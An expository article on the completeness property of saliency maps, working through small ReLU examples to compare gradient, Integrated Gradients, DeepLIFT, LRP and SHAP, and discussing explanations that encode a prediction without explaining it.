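# Completeness of saliency maps: recovering a network's output from its attribution map

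## Saliency maps, linear regions and two meanings of importance

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each feature of an input a score for how much it mattered to a neural network's decision. If the input is a photograph, the features are its pixels and the scores form an image of the same size, usually viewed as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colour scheme, in which red marks pixels that raise the output and blue marks pixels that lower it.

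Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute saliency maps, and various properties that a good map should have, including completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call a map complete if one can recover the network's output from the map and the input. They arrived at this definition while studying a conflict between two ordinary meanings of "important", which appears even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

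### What people use the maps for

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses about as well as any system of the time, but their heatmaps for certain horse photographs had almost nothing in common. One classifier was a neural network, and its high scores fell on the horse and its rider. The other was an older kind of model built on image statistics called Fisher vectors, and its high scores fell on the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag.

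A heatmap of this kind only suggests what a model relies on, so the researchers tested it by editing images. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network had a similar flaw with aeroplanes, where its answer depended partly on the padding added at the edges of pictures to make them square.

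People also use the maps to check a network's answer against expert knowledge. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, so that a specialist could see whether the high scores fell on lesions. They also found a design fault in a chemistry network after noticing that its maps gave several atoms in one molecule identical scores despite their different neighbours. The practice is still current. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source tools for computing and sorting the maps, and other groups have applied these tools to tissue samples and to the way patients walk.

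### A network with one hidden unit

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a bias, a fixed number that doesn't depend on the input. Training adjusts both weights and biases. In most networks the result then passes through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

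Srinivas and Fleuret use a network with a single such unit as one of their examples. It has the form

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁,

where the w's are weights and the b's are biases. Suppose w₀ = 1, b₀ = 4, w₁ = 2 and b₁ = 2, so that f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x + 4) + 2. If x is greater than −4, then x + 4 is positive and the ReLU changes nothing, which leaves f(x) = 2(x + 4) + 2 = 2x + 10. If x is less than −4, the ReLU outputs zero and f(x) = 2. The graph is a flat line up to −4 and a straight ramp after it. On each side the network computes nothing more than a weight times the input plus a constant, though the weight and the constant differ between the two sides.

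Larger networks work the same way. For any particular input, every ReLU in the network is either on (it passes its number along) or off (it outputs zero). Hold that pattern of on and off fixed, and the network contains no bends at all: each layer takes a weighted sum plus a constant of the layer before it, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. So for all inputs that share a pattern,

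f(x) = w · x + b,

where w · x is short for each feature times its weight, added up. A set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the input space of a ReLU network as divided into such pieces, and *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) matches each piece with the set of units whose outputs are positive there. Two neighbouring regions can happen to have the same weights and the same constant, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out, but it is easier to count them as two. There can be a great many of them, since their number may grow exponentially with the number of layers.

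The constant b in this formula is the sum of the biases of all the units that are on, each multiplied by the weights between its unit and the output. In the small network, the 10 in 2x + 10 is b₁ + b₀w₁, or 2 + 8. When x is below −4, the ReLU is off, so the 8 drops out and the constant is 2. The constant therefore changes from region to region even though the biases stay the same.

### The gradient

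The gradient of the output is the list of its derivatives with respect to the input features. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a very small amount and the others stay fixed. Inside a linear region, the gradient equals w, the list of weights, at every point. Srinivas and Fleuret build their notion of weak dependence on this kind of constancy. In the small network, the gradient is 2 to the right of −4 and 0 to the left. The gradient does not depend on the constant b. For example, raising b₁ from 2 to 1,000 adds 998 to every output but leaves the gradient unchanged.

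Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient as a saliency map for modern image networks. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a bias, and observed that the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values. One backward pass through the network computes them all. Each pixel in a colour photograph has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although the network had been trained only on labels such as "dog", without any information about where the objects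 were.

### The baseline

The gradient with respect to an input can be zero even when that input affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0. But increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

The common remedy is to compare the input with a second input, the baseline, that stands for the absence of anything of interest. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this by analogy with blame. When we say that something caused an outcome, we have in mind what would have happened without it. For photographs, they use a black image. The right choice depends on the kind of input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call the baseline a reference in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, and advise picking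 whatever one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they use an input of all zeros because the background of the pictures is all zeros. For DNA, they use either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

A different baseline can give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give an example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, using the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 whether the baseline is (0, 0) or (1, 0). With the baseline (0, 0), both features change by the same amount and contribute equally, so Integrated Gradients, a standard method, gives each a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Both results are correct, so readers cannot interpret such a map without knowing its baseline.

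### Two meanings of importance

Different methods often rank the features of the same input differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Some of this disagreement comes from choices like the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret point to a more basic reason, which is that "important" has two meanings. A feature is important in the local sense if changing it changes the output, and in the global sense if it supplies a large share of the output.

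The right-hand piece of the small network above is f(x) = 2x + 10, which outputs 12 at x = 1. The local importance of x is the slope, 2, because a small increase in x raises the output by twice as much. The global importance of x is its contribution to the output, which is 2 of the 12, with the bias supplying the other 10. The two measures are equal here only because x is 1. At x = 100 the output is 210. The local importance of x is still 2, but x now contributes 200 of the 210.

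With two features, the local and global rankings can be opposite. Ancona and colleagues, who had drawn much the same distinction two years earlier, give the example of a person whose capital in ten years will be C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. Locally, the second investment is far more important, since an extra dollar there returns about ten times as much. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first is more important globally, because it yields $105,000 of the final capital and the second yields $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, but its total is $115,000.) An investor needs the local scores to decide where to put the next dollar and the global scores to see where the money came from. Ancona and colleagues think an explanation should usually supply the global scores, while Srinivas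 and Fleuret find both kinds intuitive and want both.

For the global sense, Ancona and colleagues measure a feature's effect against a baseline, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret describe its contribution to the output itself. On their paper's poster, they define the global sense more abstractly as the ability to recover the output from the map, which is completeness.

The words "local" and "global" have another use in this field. Anders and colleagues, like many others, call any explanation of a single prediction local and reserve "global" for accounts of a model's behaviour as a whole. By that usage every saliency map is local. Here both words apply to a single prediction, and "local" refers to sensitivity while "global" refers to contribution.

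### The standard methods

Six methods account for most of the maps in this literature.

- The gradient method scores each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it, often without the sign.
- Gradient × input multiplies that derivative by the feature's own value, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, explain as a first-order estimate of how the output would respond if one set the input to zero.
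- Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value.
- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every unit's activity with its activity on the baseline and passes the differences back through the layers, so that the scores add up to the difference in output.
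- Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total the same, until it reaches the input.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores a feature by how much the expected output changes once its value is known, averaged over every order in which one could reveal the features.

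The first of these measures importance in the local sense and the other five in the global sense. For the function 2x + 10, the two kinds of measure give different values whenever x is not 1. At x = 3, the output is 16 and the gradient is 2, as it is for every x. Gradient × input gives 6, and so do Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero. SHAP also gives 6 if x has a mean of zero, because for a linear function of independent features it multiplies the weight by the feature's difference from its mean.

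The methods treat the remaining 10, which comes from the bias, in different ways. Gradient × input ignores it. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain only the difference from the baseline, f(3) − f(0) = 16 − 10, in which the bias cancels. Lundberg and Lee keep a separate number beside the map, the expected output before any features are known, which is 10 if x averages zero. In a linear example, Bach and colleagues divide the bias equally among the features. Here x is the only feature, so it would receive the whole bias and a score of 16. None of these maps has a score for the bias, because a saliency map has entries only for features.

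## Completeness defined as recovering the output

A saliency method is complete if its maps, together with the inputs, always determine the network's outputs. For the network 2x + 10 at x = 3, the LRP map contains a single score, 16, which is the output. The output can't be recovered from the gradient map, because that map doesn't include the bias of 10.

### The definition

Srinivas and Fleuret write a network as a function f, which takes an input x made of D numbers and returns one number, such as the score for "horse". A saliency map is another list of D numbers, S(x) = σ(f, x), where σ stands for the attribution method. The method may use anything about the network, including its weights and biases, as long as it returns one score per feature. The map S(x) is complete if there exists a function φ such that

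φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for all f and x.

The function φ is the decoder, which turns a map and an input back into an output. A map is complete with a baseline x₀ if there exists a φ such that

φ(S(x), S₀(x₀), x, x₀) = f(x) − f(x₀) for all f, x and x₀,

where S₀(x₀) is the map of the baseline. Here the decoder has two maps and two inputs to work with, and it only has to return the difference between the two outputs. In both cases Srinivas and Fleuret also require that φ is not a constant function of S(x), so that the decoder makes some use of the map.

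In the definition, "there exists a φ" comes before "for all f", so the decoder φ must be fixed before the network f is chosen. The decoder receives the map and the input but not the network. The method is complete if one such decoder returns the right output for every network and input.

### The objection that any map is complete

If the decoder φ could be chosen after the network f, every saliency map S would be complete. The decoder could ignore the map and contain a copy of the network, so that φ(S(x), x) = f(x). A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised this objection.

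The decoder must work for all f, so it cannot rely on a copy of one network, which would give wrong answers for other networks. A method that gives every feature of every network a score of zero is incomplete under this definition. For each x, its decoder would have to return a single number that equals the output of every network at x, and no such number exists.

The paper's supplement repeats the definition without "for all f", and the objection holds for that wording. The proof that follows uses the intended order, since it applies one φ to two different networks.

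Requiring that φ not be constant in S(x) would not have been enough by itself. For example, the network 2x + 10 has a gradient of 2 everywhere. The decoder φ(s, x) = 2x + 10 + (s − 2), where s is the gradient, varies with s but still returns the right output because it too contains a copy of the network. The definition of completeness doesn't need the extra condition once it includes "for all f", because a decoder that ignored the map would return the same number for every network at a given x.

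### A check that uses two networks

The same decoder must work for every network, so a single pair of networks can show that a method is incomplete. Suppose f and g have the same map at x but different outputs there. The decoder receives the same map and input in both cases, so it returns the same number, which is wrong for at least one of the networks.

Conversely, if no two networks have the same map but different outputs at the same input, then the map and the input together determine the output. We can then define φ(s, x) as the output shared by all networks whose map at x is s. This φ may not have a simple formula. Some maps satisfy the definition trivially, for instance by storing f(x) as the score of the first pixel.

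The networks f and f + 1 differ only by 1 in the bias of the output unit. Their gradients are the same everywhere, so the gradient is not complete. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which alter the backward pass through the ReLUs, are also insensitive to the output bias. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check in which a map must change when one randomises the network's parameters. All three methods therefore fail this check when only the output bias is randomised.

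Integrated Gradients also fails for f and f + 1, because it depends on the network only through the derivatives along the line from the baseline to the input, and these are the same for both functions. For example, with a baseline of zero, 2x + 10 and 2x + 11 both get a score of 6 at x = 3, but their outputs are 16 and 17.

This pair cannot test completeness with a baseline, because f(x) − f(x₀) is the same for both networks. ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) can, with x = 3 and a baseline of 0. Both have a gradient of 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Both output 0 at the baseline, but at x = 3 the outputs are 2 and 1. The networks have the same gradient maps but different values of f(x) − f(x₀), so the gradient is not complete even with a baseline. Gradient × input fails too, since it gives 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline for both networks. Integrated Gradients recovers both differences,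 giving 2 for ReLU(x − 1), whose slope is 1 along two thirds of the path, and 1 for ReLU(x − 2), whose slope is 1 along one third.

The result of the check depends on which networks "for all f" covers. All the pairs above use biases, so restricting f to networks without biases would exclude them.

### Why completeness with a baseline is weaker

A complete method is always complete with a baseline as well. If φ recovers outputs, one can apply it at both points and subtract:

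φ(S(x), x) − φ(S(x₀), x₀) = f(x) − f(x₀).

This is why Srinivas and Fleuret remark that the definition with a baseline is the more general one.

Integrated Gradients is a counterexample to the converse. Let x′ be the method's own baseline. The scores at x sum to f(x) − f(x′), and the scores at x₀ sum to f(x₀) − f(x′), so subtracting the second sum from the first gives f(x) − f(x₀). For example, if f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and x′ = 0, the scores at 3 and 2 are 2 and 1, and their difference is f(3) − f(2) = 1. This subtraction works for every network and every x₀, so the method is complete with a baseline, even though it is not complete, as the pair f and f + 1 showed.

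Recovering the output from the map requires one more number, the output at the baseline x′. People who use these methods often choose a baseline where the output is close to zero, which makes the scores sum approximately to the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline output is near zero, and report that a black image usually meets this condition in image networks. Bach and colleagues likewise want to measure contributions from points where the classifier's output is 0, which they treat as its state of greatest uncertainty. This is reasonable for a particular network whose baseline output someone has checked, but it does not make the method complete, because the map does not show whether that output was 0 or 1.

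Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that, without a baseline, scores cannot always add up to f(x) if features the network ignores must score zero. Their counterexample is a constant network. If a network outputs 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so a method that satisfies their sensitivity axiom gives every feature a score of 0, and the scores add up to 0 rather than 5.

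The check with two networks shows that this result also holds for decoders that do something other than add the scores. If a method gives zero to every feature a network ignores, a network that always outputs 5 and one that always outputs 6 both get a map of zeros, so no decoder can tell them apart. Any complete method must therefore sometimes give a non-zero score to a feature that the network ignores. LRP does this when it divides a bias equally among the features.

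### Scores that add up

Before Srinivas and Fleuret, researchers defined completeness with one fixed decoder φ, addition, so the objection about φ = f could not arise. This special case, additive completeness, goes back to game theory. Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it requires the shares to add up to the whole payoff. Sarpong and Commey list this requirement, called the efficiency axiom, as the game-theoretic form of completeness. Economists have also divided the cost of a project among its participants in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients corresponds to one of the economists' rules, the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974.

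**Conservation in LRP.** Bach and colleagues require the scores, which they call relevances and write as R, to have the same total in every layer from the output back to the pixels:

f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾.

They call this a conservation law and show that it does not guarantee a sensible map. The function f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ illustrates their argument. At the point (1, 1), its output is 2. One rule divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, which gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Another uses the terms themselves, 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, but the first rule gives x₂ a positive score even though x₂ lowered the output.

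The law also holds only approximately for the rules that Bach and colleagues use in neural networks. Their basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the unit's total, and the bias is part of that total. For example, 2 · ReLU(x + 4) + 2 outputs 12 at x = 1. The hidden unit receives the 10 it contributed, and the output bias absorbs the other 2. Inside the hidden unit, x contributed 1 of the total of 5, so it receives a fifth of the 10, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 8. The score of x is therefore 2, the same as gradient × input. (A small constant that Bach and colleagues add to keep the division stable absorbs a little more.) LRP is complete only if the biases' share is redistributed over the inputs, an option that Bach and colleagues mention. In this example, that would raise the score of x to 12.

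**Summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT.** Shrikumar and colleagues stated a similar rule in 2016 for differences. The contributions to a unit must add up to the difference between its activity and its activity on the baseline, provided that they come from a full set of its inputs without redundant ones. The Shrikumar and colleagues paper of 2017 calls this summation-to-delta and writes it as

Σ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt,

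where Δt is the change in the activity of unit t and C(Δxᵢ, Δt) is the part of it that comes from the change in xᵢ.

The DeepLIFT paper illustrates the method's advantage over gradient × input with a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9 the output is 0, and gradient × input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the score of x jumps to 10.1. The scores sum to the output only if the bias also gets a score of −10, an idea that Srinivas and Fleuret later developed into full-gradients. DeepLIFT never gives a score to a bias, and with a baseline of 0 its score for x at 10.1 is 0.1.

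**The completeness axiom of Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues use the word "completeness" for the equation

Σ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′),

and credit DeepLIFT and LRP with having recognised that the property is desirable. They describe it as a sanity check that the method is reasonably comprehensive in its accounting. It matters most, in their view, when people use the output as a number and not only to pick the top label, as when a model estimates insurance premiums.

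The proof uses the straight line from x′ to x. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the output's derivative with respect to that feature times the rate at which the feature changes. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in output. Each feature's part of this total is its Integrated Gradients score.

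The same proof works for any smooth path between the two points, so the equation determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁. A method from the cost-sharing literature, which averages over the possible orders of switching on the features, attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

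**Local accuracy in SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee include a constant in the equation. If aᵢ is the score of feature i, they require

f(x) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ,

where a₀ is the output expected before any feature is known. They show that DeepLIFT fits the same equation with a₀ equal to the output at its baseline.

Whether SHAP is complete depends on whether a₀ counts as part of the explanation. If it does, adding a₀ to the sum of the scores recovers the output, but the explanation has D + 1 numbers instead of D. The scores alone can't recover the output, because f and f + 1 have the same scores and differ only in a₀. The scores are still complete with a baseline, since a₀ is the same for every input and cancels in f(x) − f(x₀).

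Scores of this form do not automatically recover the network's output. LIME replaces groups of features with neutral values in many combinations, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs. The fitted sum need not match every recorded output, so LIME's scores can fail to recover the output at x. Lundberg and Lee later corrected this by changing the weights in the fit. Their formula gives infinite weight to two combinations, the one with every feature present and the one with every feature absent, which forces the fit to be exact at both.

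Srinivas and Fleuret present their definition as a generalisation of these equations. It counts some maps as complete even though their scores are not shares of the output. For example, at the point (4, 5), f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ has output 22 and gradient (3, 2). The gradient's scores add up to 5, but a decoder may multiply each score by its feature before adding, which gives 22. If all networks were weighted sums like this one, with no constant, the gradient would be complete but not additively complete.

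### Which methods are complete

The table applies the definition to the standard methods on ReLU networks with biases. In it, x′ is the method's baseline, and b is the constant of the linear region that contains x.

| Method | Total of the scores | Complete | Complete with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no fixed relation to the output | no | no |
| Gradient × input | f(x) − b | no | no |
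| LRP, biases absorb their share | f(x) − b | no | no |
| LRP, biases' share redistributed | f(x) | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(x′) | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | f(x) − f(x′) | no | yes |
| SHAP, without a₀ | f(x) − a₀ | no | yes |

Integrated Gradients leaves out f(x′), which is the same for every input to a given network. Gradient × input leaves out the constant b, which changes from one linear region to the next and so does not cancel when x and x₀ lie in different regions.

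Published tables do not always separate the two properties. Sarpong and Commey treat LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients as satisfying one completeness axiom about the difference from a baseline, although the conservation law they quote for LRP concerns the output itself. They also list SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, among the methods that lack additive completeness. The check with f and f + 1 gives the stronger result that no decoder can recover the output from either kind of map, because adding 1 to the output leaves both unchanged.

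Their tables wrongly mark FullGrad, the single saliency map that Srinivas and Fleuret make from full-gradients, as exactly complete. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves call it approximate. FullGrad rescales each of its parts to run from 0 to 1, so the networks f and 2f have the same map but different outputs.

### Other meanings of "complete"

Completeness has at least two other technical meanings in writing about explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a ranking of features is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. The paper proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once complete, faithful to each trained model, and stable across retraining.

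The argument starts from two correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a model that assesses loans. Retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse which of the two matters more. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every trained model, so a ranking that is both complete and stable misdescribes the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature.

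Caraker and colleagues use "completeness" for a property of feature rankings. They warn in a footnote that this is not SHAP's completeness axiom, and neither property implies the other. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), the two Integrated Gradients scores of ½ add up to the change in output but leave the features tied. For 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 10, the gradient ranks x₁ above x₂ but does not determine the output. The ranking property is also easy to confuse with recovering the output, because Caraker and colleagues cite Srinivas and Fleuret's result about complete maps, which uses the word in that second sense.

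The other meaning of completeness comes from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it proves only true ones. Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention a 2022 paper by Gupta and colleagues that adapts both ideas to saliency maps.

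## The argument that an attribution should encode the whole computation

Srinivas and Fleuret justify their definition of completeness in a single sentence. If we expect a saliency map to encode the computation that a network performs, they argue, then we must be able to recover the output from the map and the input. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. A saliency map should encode the computation behind the network's decision.
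2. Whatever encodes a computation determines its result for a given input.
3. Therefore the map and the input should determine the network's output.

An encoded computation determines its result, because anyone who has both the procedure and the input can carry it out. The argument also doesn't need the map at x to describe the network everywhere. For the network that equals 2x + 10 to the right of −4, a map at x = 3 that somehow conveyed both the 2 and the 10 would be enough, whatever the network does to the left of −4.

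The claim that a map should encode the computation at all is more doubtful. A map has one number per feature, while a network can have millions of weights, so the map must leave things out. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves doubt that one score per feature is the right format. We can still recognise a bicycle in a photograph with any single pixel missing, but less easily with a whole wheel missing, so the importance of the wheel doesn't follow from the importance of its pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret respond by proposing a larger explanation, but they still require it to encode the computation.

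Recovering the output is useful mainly as a test of the map, since anyone with the network can compute the output directly. If the output can't be determined from the map and the input, the map has left out part of the computation, as the gradient of 2x + 10 leaves out the 10. By this argument, recovery is necessary for encoding the computation but not sufficient, because a map can allow recovery without encoding anything of interest.

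### Maps that pass and explain nothing

The simplest example is a flat map, which gives every feature the score f(x)/D, where D is the number of features. Adding the scores recovers the output for every network and input, so the map is complete, and even additively complete. At the point (4, 5), the network 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 22 and gets the scores 11 and 11. The network 5x₁ + 2 also outputs 22 there and gets the same scores, although it ignores x₂.

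Flat maps could not have revealed that the horse classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of the photograph. A classifier that relies on the tag and one that relies on the horse get identical flat maps whenever their outputs for "horse" are equal. Srinivas and Fleuret's condition that the decoder must make some use of the map doesn't exclude flat maps, because addition uses every score. Excluding them requires a further condition, such as the sensitivity axiom, which gives a score of zero to any feature that doesn't affect the network's output. Requiring the scores in each subregion of an image to match the network's output on that subregion would also exclude them.

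The other extreme is a list of the activations of all the neurons in the network. A decoder can recover the output by reading the last entry, as long as the list includes the output neuron. The test of recovery applies to this list too, although it isn't a saliency map, because its entries belong to neurons rather than features. A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper remarked that one could call such a list an explanation, "but it's not a very useful explanation". The reviewer placed full-gradients, which score the neurons' biases as well as the input features, somewhere between an ordinary map and the full list, and wasn't sure how useful they would be on their own. Most of the uses the reviewer thought of needed scores for the input.

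The flat map fails because it contains only the computation's result. The list of activations records almost everything the network did with the input, but it fails because nobody can read it. So an explanation that satisfies the first premise may still explain little.

### Explanations that signal the prediction

Using a flat map would be a deliberate choice, but some methods learn to convey the network's answer in a way that looks like an explanation. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this behaviour in methods that keep a few features of each input instead of scoring all of them.

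Two such methods, L2X and INVASE, train a pair of networks together. The selector receives the whole input and selects which features to keep. The predictor receives a masked input, with a blank value in place of each dropped feature, and predicts the class. Training rewards the pair when the predictor is right and the selector has kept few features. This is meant to teach the selector to find the features that matter. But the masked input also shows which features were kept, so the selector can encode the class in its choice of features.

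With handwritten digits, for example, the selector can recognise the digit by itself and then keep one particular pixel for a 3, another for a 4, and so on. The predictor only has to learn which pixel stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, then the selector keeps at most one feature of any input at the optimum of the training objective. In practice, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, L2X's predictor was right 96.0% of the time from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that used the whole image.

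The same mechanism can hide a feature that every prediction depends on. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. The level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines which other test is informative: heart imaging if the level is abnormal, perhaps a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose one of the two tests and keep only that test. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the test it receives, so troponin never appears in the explanation. In three artificial datasets where one feature determined which formula produced the label, L2X kept that feature for 24% to 62% of inputs, and INVASE kept it for 38% to 47%.

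These explanations do very well on recovery. The predictor is a learned decoder, but a fixed table matching pixels to digits would also recover the predicted digit for every network that classifies digits. Fixing the decoder before choosing the network therefore doesn't prevent this kind of code.

Jethani and colleagues propose a way to detect explanations that encode the prediction in their choice of features. They use EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Each feature has an even chance of being kept, whatever the image, so the choice of features carries no information about the label and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. In the ideal case, it gives the true probability of each label given those values. One then feeds it the explanations and compares its accuracy with that of the method's own predictor. A network trained on the explanations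 themselves would not work for this test because it could learn the code.

EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time on the single pixels from L2X, little better than guessing among ten digits. On the selections from INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues built REAL-X, whose predictor is trained on random masks and so can't learn to decode the selector's choices. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

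In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) constructed explanations that encode the prediction and still pass the check. They count an explanation as an encoding if its method uses the model's predicted label and nothing else about the model. Their examples come from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For each token (a word or part of a word), they computed how much more often it occurs in reviews with one label than the other. To explain a prediction, they selected the tokens in the review that were most typical of the predicted label.

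The model was right 92.5% of the time, and Hsia and colleagues counted the trick as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10 points lower. EVAL-X reached 61.5% with one token per review, 83.7% with ten, and 92.4% with a hundred, so this trick needs more than one token to escape detection. Another of their methods searches the review for a token that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. With direct access to EVAL-X, this method needs only one token to match the model's accuracy exactly. For the case without access, they trained four imitations of EVAL-X and had them vote, which passed the check with explanations of 50 tokens or more.

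EVAL-X misses these explanations because their tokens predict the label. A word like "superb" is evidence that a review is positive, unlike the pixel in an L2X explanation, which is an arbitrary signal. The explanations are faulty because they leave out conflicting evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "boring", the method shows only "superb" when the prediction is positive and only "boring" when it is negative.

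Ordinary saliency methods can be one-sided in the same way. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients compute their scores for one chosen class, and may give low scores to features that count against it. In their example, a hospital's notes say that a patient "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission given the full notes is 55%. If the highest-scoring words leave out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. When the chosen class is the true label, the top features can predict the label better than the whole input does. Using the model's predicted label instead removes this advantage on average, but for particular inputs the top features can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

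**A general definition.** In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) identify the extra predictive power of such explanations through conditional dependence. The idea is to ask whether the choice of features is informative about the label even after one knows the values of those features. Let S be a set of features, x_S their values and y the label. The explanation encodes if, for some S,

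P(y | x_S, the method chose S) ≠ P(y | x_S).

The L2X pixel meets this condition because its brightness doesn't determine the digit, while L2X's choice of that pixel nearly does. The film reviews meet it too. The word "superb" makes a positive label more likely, and knowing that the method picked it over "boring" makes that label more likely still. A method that keeps the same features for every input can't encode, because its choice carries no information. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations that large language models wrote on a task they examined.

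The argument for completeness begins with a map that encodes the computation, but the recovery test only shows that the map and input together determine the result. Recovery is therefore not sufficient, since L2X shows that training can produce explanations that determine the result without encoding the computation.

### What additive scores reveal about nearby inputs

Integrated Gradients and SHAP compute their scores by fixed formulas, so they don't learn codes as L2X does. The objection to them is about what people infer from the scores. For instance, a 2021 study of cancer trials used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria mattered, and took values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no more reliable than guessing.

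Their theorem concerns methods that satisfy both additive completeness with a baseline and linearity. The baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over that distribution. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature must get the score it would have if its own function were the entire network. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the smoothness of f. The flat map lacks linearity. For 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (4, 5) with a baseline of zero, linearity requires scores of 12 and 10, but the flat map gives 11 and 11.

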